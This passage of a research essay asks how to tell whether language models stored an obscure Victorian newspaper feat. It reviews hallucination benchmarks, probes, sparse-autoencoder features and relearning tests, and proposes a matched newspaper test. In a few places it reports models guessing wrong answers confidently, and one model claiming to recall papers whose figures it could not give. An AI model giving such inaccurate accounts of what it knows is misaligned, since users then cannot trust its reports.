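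The paper's 2026 version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment that gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and explained the scoring in each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of three and nine points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Telling a model that wrong answers lose points should therefore remove some guesses about Hale, but a name that it still gives could easily be wrong.

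### How well current models decline

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models have no tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions a model did not get right:

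hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39 per cent each, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. It was slightly less accurate than those two models but gave many fewer wrong answers.

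Models improved a good deal over the following year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops the questions that had become too easy. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. These figures imply that Gemini answered about 59 per cent of questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate, at 68 per cent, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of questions wrongly, or roughly 70 per cent of those it did not get right.

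Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. The low rate shows that it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but doesn't show that it can answer more questions correctly.

If Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both failed to name Hale, we should therefore expect Argon to decline and Fable to give a wrong name, even if their weights contained the same information about him. But the rates could be quite different for a Victorian walking match, because the benchmark favours professional subjects and recent sources.

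To use "I don't know" as evidence of absence, we would need to know how often a model declines when it never stored the fact and how often it declines when it stored the fact but can't recall it. The benchmark doesn't separate these cases. Suppose the rates were 90 and 60 per cent, and that we already knew the model couldn't name Hale and thought the two explanations equally likely. If the model then declined to answer, the probability that it never stored the name would rise only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the two rates were equal, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

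### Asking a model how sure it is

A researcher could also ask for a confidence score instead of a yes or no. *Who's in the weights?*, a small online experiment, asked 13 models about 291 real people and had them rate from 0 to 100 how sure they were of who each person was. One model's scores averaged about 90 and another's about 18, so a score of 50 for Hale could be unusually low for the first model and unusually high for the second.

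The models agreed more closely on who was better known, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the rankings of a typical pair. Hale's score is therefore more useful when compared with the scores the same model gives similar people. Two other results are relevant to him. Athletes scored lower than other groups of roughly similar fame, and German footballers who shared their full name with other notable people scored slightly lower than those who did not. The study used an unrepresentative sample of 291 people and did not check the models' stated confidence against facts about each person.

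Some evidence suggests that a model can learn how much it has read about a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people, each diary one to eight entries long, and then asked for all of one person's entries. Small models tended to produce a random number of entries, but larger models learned to stop at the right number when trained on enough diaries.

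But the researchers had also trained the models on the correct answers to this question for 90 per cent of the diarists, which commercial developers have no reason to do for Victorian walkers. The experiment did not test whether a model can tell that it has read nothing about a person, because every diarist had written at least one entry. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion weights.

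### What a probe can find

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. Allen-Zhu and Li used a classifier of this kind with their biographies. Training a probe does not change the model's weights.

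In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for facts that models had stored but did not produce. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

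They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability that it would produce the answer or respond "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe used the model's activations after it had processed the question and the proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

For each question, they measured knowledge as

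*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
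| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in only three pairs, so *K* was 0.375. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight, so *K* was 1. "Volvo Buses" had the highest probe score, although Gemma never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

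The probe's average *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of the best output-based score, with the advantage ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet in 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That share fell to 7.2 per cent when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1 per cent.

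In about one in six of the cases where 1,000 attempts all failed, the model's activations still favoured the right answer. That proportion could differ in frontier models, which are much larger than the three in this study. So a thousand wrong names for the backward walker would not rule out that "Thomas Hale" was somewhere in the weights.

### Does the probe only measure recognition?

The probe measures recognition rather than recall, because the researchers gave the model the right answer. The study's results show the difference. Choosing the answer with the best probe score from the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32 per cent when the researchers added the right answer to the list, so the models could use the extra information only when someone else supplied the answer.

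Recognition is still enough to challenge a claim that the fact is absent. If a probe of the activations consistently ranks "Thomas Hale" above other names, and nothing in the question points to him, the ranking has to reflect information in the weights. This evidence is also stronger than a correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question. If a researcher gave the model Hale's name and 199 equally plausible others, a probe with no relevant information would have only a 1 in 200 chance of ranking his first.

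It is hard to make the names equally plausible. A probe might rank Hale first because his name sounds Victorian, or because it is common and most of the others are odd. It might also rank a well-known walker like Townsend first because the model associates him with walking. The researcher could check for this by using the same names with a different feat. If "Thomas Hale" also came first for a swimming record, his high rank for the backward walk would be little evidence that the model knew about the walk.

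A low rank wouldn't show that the fact was missing, because another method might detect it. Gekhman and colleagues chose a simple linear classifier and did not try to find the best method. Outsiders can't probe a closed model, because the developer doesn't release its activations.

### Features that mark a name as known

A probe needs a proposed answer, but some internal signals appear as soon as a model reads a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

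"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some of the models' internal features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the invented name "Michael Joordan".

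To test whether these features affected the answers, the researchers strengthened them in the chat version of the smaller model, which has 2 billion weights. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by weakening the process that retrieves facts about a name. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

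Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that response. Anthropic's researchers suggested that many invented answers occur when this suppression happens by mistake, for instance when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

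These findings make it harder to interpret a response about Hale. Many men have had his name, so "Thomas Hale" might activate a known-name feature even if the model has never read about the baker. That could suppress the model's tendency to decline and lead it to make up an answer confidently. A model that had read about the baker only under the OCR misspelling "Thomas Hule" might treat the correct spelling as unfamiliar and decline to answer.

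An unknown-name feature doesn't show that the name was absent from the training corpus either. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model could recall facts about it, so their unknown group could include names that appeared many times in the training data. They acknowledge that some names may be in the wrong group because the model guessed correctly or failed to recall something it had stored. The feature can't help with "Who walked 40 miles backwards in 1887?", because the question contains no name.

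### The relearning test

Another possible test asks how quickly a model learns the fact when somebody teaches it directly. The idea comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, waited until he had forgotten them, and learned them again. He measured what remained by the time he saved:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time.

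If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 40 per cent. This method can detect a memory too weak to recall. Similarly, a fact that a language model has stored but can't recall should be quicker to teach than a new one.

A researcher could train a copy of an open model on the statement that Thomas Hale walked 40 miles backwards in 1887, counting the updates until it names him in answer to an ordinary question. Nobody knows how long the model originally took to learn about Hale, if it ever did, so the researcher has to compare him with new facts of the same kind, each taught to a fresh copy. If the new facts took 20 updates on average and Hale took 12, the estimated savings would again be 40 per cent.

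The result could easily mislead, because some facts are easier to learn than others. A model might learn "Thomas Hale" faster than "Ebenezer Trickett" just because it has seen the words "Thomas" and "Hale" more often. One remedy is to teach some copies of the model that Hale walked backwards and others that someone with an equally common name did, then repeat the test with an invented feat. If the model has stored the real connection between Hale and the backward walk, it should learn his name faster than the other name only for that feat.

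The training updates also have to be small. If a few large updates can teach a model any short statement, it will learn old and new facts in about the same time. Smaller updates would be more likely to show a difference, but the researcher would have to repeat the test enough times to distinguish a small advantage from chance. Earlier training could even slow the learning if it had made the model very likely to answer "John Townsend" to questions about walking backwards.

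Two experiments give some reason to think relearning could work as a test for rare facts, though neither validates it. O'Neill and colleagues' models kept traces of facts they could no longer recall, which might make those facts faster to relearn. Yin and colleagues' reconstruction method relies on a similar idea, but it detects training text rather than stored facts.

To validate this test, researchers would need to plant invented facts in a model's pretraining data and keep a matched set out. After training, they would select the planted facts that the model had encoded but could not recall, and check whether it learned those faster than the facts kept out. They would also need to test planted facts that the model showed no sign of having encoded. If it learned those faster too, the test would be detecting earlier exposure to the text, and a fast result for Hale would not show that the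 model had ever learned his name.

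## A test for a feat found only in newspapers

Nobody seems to have tested systematically what language models know about feats recorded only in newspapers. A researcher could adapt methods already used on novels, encyclopedia articles and invented biographies. The test would have to cover hundreds of feats, because a single failure to name Thomas Hale has too many possible causes. The design below is untried, and most of the numbers in its calculations are assumptions.

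### Choosing the feats

The researcher needs four groups of feats.

| Group | Source of the feats | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable | Newspapers whose text anyone can download | How often a model names people whose reports it could easily have read |
| Unscanned | Newspapers with no known scan | How often it names people whose reports it almost certainly never read |
| Invented | The researcher | How often it guesses the "right" name by luck |
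| Well-known | Encyclopedias and history books | Whether the questions and the marking work |

The main comparison is between feats reported in downloadable newspapers and feats reported in unscanned ones. If a model names the right person more often for the downloadable group, its training data probably included some of those newspapers.

Langlais' dataset would be a convenient source of feats from downloadable newspapers, because it gives the date of each item. The researcher could pick issues at random and keep the feats whose reports include a legible name. For the unscanned group, someone would have to read paper copies or microfilm in a library and ask whether the library has ever scanned them. A private scan could still exist, as Oxford's arrangement with OpenAI showed.

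The next step is to search the web, digitised books and newspaper archives for each person and feat. The search should find only the newspaper reports for a downloadable feat and nothing for an unscanned one. A reprint in a scanned newspaper would therefore rule out an unscanned feat.

The researcher should record the date of each search. Cargnelutti and colleagues released their Boston newspaper text in August 2026 and call it a first iteration, so a newspaper that was in no open dataset in July may have been in one by September. The "unscanned" label is therefore reliable only for models whose developers finished collecting data before the search.

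Each feat reported in a downloadable newspaper should be paired with one reported only in unscanned newspapers, from the same period and a town of similar size. The two feats should be of the same kind, because models may know more about walking matches than about ploughing contests. The two names should also be about equally common, because a model that guesses common names will sometimes be right. The researcher could use a census to check how common each name was.

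For the invented feats, the researcher could take real reports from unscanned newspapers and change the names, places and achievements. Asking a chatbot to write the reports would be easier, but a model might respond differently to a chatbot's imitation than to a genuine report. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models imitate English writing from 1831 to 1930. On the hardest writing tasks, the best model scored 71.7 on a scale where genuine passages average 90. Models could also often tell their own weak imitations from genuine passages.

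The well-known feats should include some of the same kind and period as Hale's, such as Captain Matthew Webb's swim across the English Channel in 1875. If a model can't name Webb, the researcher should check the settings and the marking before concluding anything about Hale.

### What to ask

The researcher should switch off search and any memory of earlier conversations, and start a new conversation for every prompt. Otherwise a multiple-choice question could give away the name that a later prompt asks for. The researcher should also instruct the model to give its best guess even when unsure, which reduces refusals. The invented feats show how often such guesses succeed.

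Asking whether the model has heard of the walk would be much less useful. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 research papers. The researchers then asked for each paper's main effect size, a measure of how large its result was. None of the model's figures for those papers came within 0.20 of the correct value.

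The table lists the prompts in order from the least help to the most. The meaning given for each success applies if the prompts above it failed.

| Prompt | Wording for Hale | What a right answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | In 1887 a man walked 40 miles backwards in under 12 hours. What was his name? | The model has stored the name and can recall it |
| Reverse question | What unusual feat did Thomas Hale, a baker, perform in 1887? | It can get from the name to the feat, but not from the feat to the name |
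| Both questions with thinking | The same wording, with thinking switched on | It has probably stored the fact but needs extra computation to recall it |
| Multiple choice | Who walked 40 miles backwards in 1887: William Pratt, Thomas Hale, George Marsh or Henry Dunn? | It recognises the name, or has guessed |
| Original report, cut before the name | The report up to "the crowd gave three cheers for Mr." | It has encoded the name but produces it only in a familiar context |

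Calderon and colleagues would call the second question direct, because the newspaper names Hale before it describes his walk. An answer should count only if it says he walked backwards, since "he walked a long way" is an easy guess about a Victorian in the news.

The researcher should collect eight answers to each prompt and shuffle the multiple-choice options, as Calderon and colleagues did, so that the right answer appears in each position twice. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it tends to pick the first option. The four names should also be equally plausible.

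The last prompt is difficult to use with Hale's report because the report opens with his name, leaving no earlier text to give the model. If the report names him again near the end, the researcher can blank out the first mention and end the prompt just before the second. If it names him only once, the researcher can blank out the name and ask the model to fill it in. *OWL* (2025), which tests models on world literature, treats success at filling in a missing name as a likely sign of memorization, because characters' names are hard to predict.

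If the model fails or refuses every prompt, the report could have been missing from the corpus, included but not learned, or stored in a way that none of these prompts can retrieve.

### The closest existing tests

In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) tested models on 60,000 questions that a program had written from New York Times articles of 1987 to 2007. The models had to answer using only what they had learned in training. Many of the questions concerned minor events or small details. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave the exact answer to 10.7 per cent of the 60,000, compared with 52.0 per cent of 1,000 questions about major events from the same years. When an answer could include extra words, the figures were 21.7 and 66.8 per cent.

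These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the New York Times is a much easier case than an 1887 weekly, because other newspapers and websites covered many of the same events and some answers can be guessed. For example, one question is what Ankara's official aid bill was for in 1997, and the answer is Cyprus.

*ChroniclingAmericaQA* (Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt, 2024) contains about 487,000 questions based on American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. It gave every model the relevant passage, so its results measure reading, not memory. The largest Llama 2 model included the right answer in 48 per cent of its responses when it had a corrected version of the passage, and in 6 per cent when it had the original OCR text.

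Nobody seems to have published a closed-book run on this dataset, and many of the questions would not work in one. "Who was fined $1 by the mayor?" is clear only to someone reading the *Marion Daily Mirror* of 30 July 1907, where the answer is Parker. The program that replaced words like "Saturday" with full dates also produced impossible dates, such as "October 60, 1832". The questions and answers have been online since 2024, so a newer model could have learned them from the dataset itself. A researcher would do better to find new feats and write new questions.

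Underwood and colleagues ran a small test closer to the last prompt in the table. They chose 60 obscure or fictional names from 16 old books and gave four models, including GPT-5.4, about 100 words of text around each name, with the name blanked out. All 240 answers were wrong. Because all four models were tested on the same 60 names, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The test also doesn't show whether any of the models had been trained on the books.

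*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the same kind of task, models filled in blanked names more accurately in arXiv papers labelled as training data than in other arXiv papers. The gap was about 10 percentage points for newer models. It would probably be smaller for provincial walkers, because names in scientific papers often recur in other papers.

### What one answer about Hale shows

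Suppose *p* is the probability, before the test, that Hale's report was in the corpus. Let *r* be the chance that the model names him if it was, and *g* the chance of a lucky guess if it was not. After a failure, the probability that the report was in the corpus becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

After a success it becomes

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*g*].

We can assume even odds that the report was in the corpus, so *p* is 0.5, and that *r* is 5 per cent and *g* is 1 per cent. The 5 per cent combines learning and recall. For example, the model could have a 20 per cent chance of learning the name and a 25 per cent chance of recalling it once learned.

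With these assumptions, a failure leaves a probability of

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49 per cent.

The researcher has learned almost nothing about the corpus. A success would raise the probability to 0.05 / 0.06, or about 83 per cent. The table shows how the results change with better recall but the same starting odds and guessing rate.

| Chance of naming the person if the report was in the corpus | Probability it was there after a failure | Probability it was there after a success |
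|---|---|---|
| 5% (an obscure feat) | 49% | 83% |
| 30% | 41% | 97% |
| 95% (a famous feat) | 5% | 99% |

If the model would almost certainly have named a feat that was in its training data, its failure to do so is therefore good evidence that the feat was absent. Failure is very poor evidence of absence for Hale's feat, and would be even if the model were perfectly honest about what it could remember.

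The same failure is slightly stronger evidence about whether the model learned the name. Under the assumptions above, the chance that the model was trained on the report and learned the name falls from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. The fact was probably never in the weights, but that conclusion rests mostly on our starting assumptions.

The value of a success depends heavily on how often the model guesses correctly by luck. If that happened once in a thousand attempts, naming Hale would raise the probability from 50 to 98 per cent, but if it happened 5 per cent of the time, the probability would stay at 50. The test needs invented feats to measure this guessing rate. If a model got none of 285 invented feats right, the researcher could be 95 per cent confident that its guessing rate was no higher than about 1 per cent.

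A membership test has similar limits. Banaei and colleagues measured a detection rate of 3.8 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. At those rates, if a text starts with a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data, a negative result lowers that chance to about 49 per cent and a positive result raises it to about 79 per cent.

Combining the two tests doesn't help much when both fail. If their results were independent, the probability that the report was in the training data would be about 48 per cent after two failures and about 95 per cent after two successes. The results are unlikely to be fully independent, because a report that leaves a strong statistical trace is probably also easier to recall, so 95 per cent may be too high.

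### Why the test needs hundreds of feats

If a model names the right person for 5 per cent of feats whose newspaper reports can be downloaded and 1 per cent of those whose reports are unscanned, the difference will show up only in large groups. With 20 feats in each group, the expected numbers of right answers are 1 and 0.2, and the model could easily get none right in either group.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of feats needed in each group:

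*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]<sup>2</sup> / (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *a* and *b* are the two success rates, 0.05 and 0.01, and *m* is their average, 0.03. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.842, as before, to an 80 per cent chance of detection. The result is

*n* = 0.4549 / 0.0016 ≈ 284.3,

so each group needs 285 feats. The model would then name about 14 people from the downloadable group and 3 from the unscanned group. The formula is less reliable with such small counts, and a more cautious version gives about 330.

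The number of feats needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Telling 10 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 100 feats per group, while telling 3 per cent from 1 per cent takes nearly 770. Eight answers about Hale still count as one feat, because asking again about the same report doesn't show how the model would do on other reports.

Running the prompts for 1,140 feats in four groups might cost a few hundred dollars, since Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully testing a frontier model on their 2,150 facts costs about $500. Collecting the 285 unscanned feats would take more than six months for a researcher who found and checked two each working day. About 200 unscanned feats would be enough if the downloadable group grew to about 800.

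### From a group result to a single feat

If the groups were well matched, a clear difference on the open question would show that the model had learned names from some of the downloadable newspapers, or from a source that copied them. The researcher still wouldn't know which reports were in the training data. About 3 of the 14 right answers would probably be lucky guesses, and the researcher couldn't tell which ones.

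The group result could still raise our estimate for Hale a great deal. Suppose his report was in the downloadable collection, and the difference between the groups, along with other evidence, convinced us that 90 per cent of that collection had reached the corpus. The probability that the model was trained on his report would then be about 90 per cent, and it would barely fall if the model failed to name him.

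If the groups had equal scores, the newspapers could still have been in the corpus, because a model could be trained on every downloadable report and learn almost none of the names. The researcher could then compare the groups on the multiple-choice question and the cut report, which may detect facts that the model can't recall. These comparisons need their own sample-size calculations.

### Trying the test where the training data is known

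The least certain number in these calculations is the 5 per cent chance that a model names a person whose report was in its corpus. A researcher could measure it by running the test first on an open model such as OLMo and searching its training text for each report. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) similarly sorts questions by whether a model's training data contains the answer, searching first for matching words and then for passages with a similar meaning. For old newspapers, the search would also have to allow for OCR errors.

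This would identify downloadable reports that a filter had removed and any "unscanned" feats that had reached the corpus. The resulting recall rate would apply only to that model, and a larger one might recall more.

Another trial could use talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on English text from before 1931, and its "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on recent web pages. The download page for both models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists the twin as a tool for controlled comparisons. If the newspapers in talkie's training data include the downloadable ones, talkie should beat its twin on feats from those newspapers but not on feats from unscanned ones.

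The page offers the twin only as a base model, which has not been trained to answer questions. Luo and colleagues found that the base version of talkie correctly described and dated only 2.9 per cent of historical events, far below the conversational version's score. The researcher should therefore compare the two base models on the cut reports, which only require them to continue a text.

### Keeping the test usable

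Once a web page names Hale alongside his walk, later models can learn about it there, so a right answer is no longer evidence that a model learned it from a newspaper. Publishing an invented feat causes the same problem. Any walker who has already appeared as a published example, including Hale, is therefore unsuitable for the real test.

Underwood and colleagues published only a sample of their questions for this reason. They also argue that it is too late to create a truly secret test from historical texts, because the past is finite. This is a serious problem for digitised books, but less so for a newspaper that exists only on paper, at least until somebody scans it.

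A researcher could keep the list private and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one name would produce a different code, so readers could later confirm that the researcher had not altered the list after seeing the results. The file should also contain the marking rules.

A developer may also keep the prompts and use them for training. The multiple-choice question is the riskiest, since it contains both the feat and the right name. The researcher should send it only through a service whose terms rule out training on it, or run an open model on their own computer.

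Chat services may also search the web without being asked, as they could in the Doctor Fry test. The developer's programming interface, with no tools attached, is safer than the app. The researcher can check for search access by asking about a news story from the previous day. If the model gives the correct details, it has access to search.

Libraries don't choose newspapers for scanning at random, and this is the hardest problem to remove. They may favour papers that come from larger towns, ran for longer or are already used by historians, and such papers may have reported feats that more people talked about. A model could then do better on the downloadable group because it learned about the feats from another source that the web search missed. Matching on town size reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

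One solution is to test the same feats on models from before and after a collection's release. If the gap between the groups appears only in the newer models, differences in fame can't easily explain it, because the feats have not changed. The newer models might be better at recalling obscure facts in general, but that should improve the scores for both groups.

A library that is about to digitise its newspapers could make the comparison even fairer by pairing similar titles and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to release first, much as Banaei and colleagues did when choosing which documents to put into training. Researchers could collect feats from both sets before the first release, then test models that came out after it.
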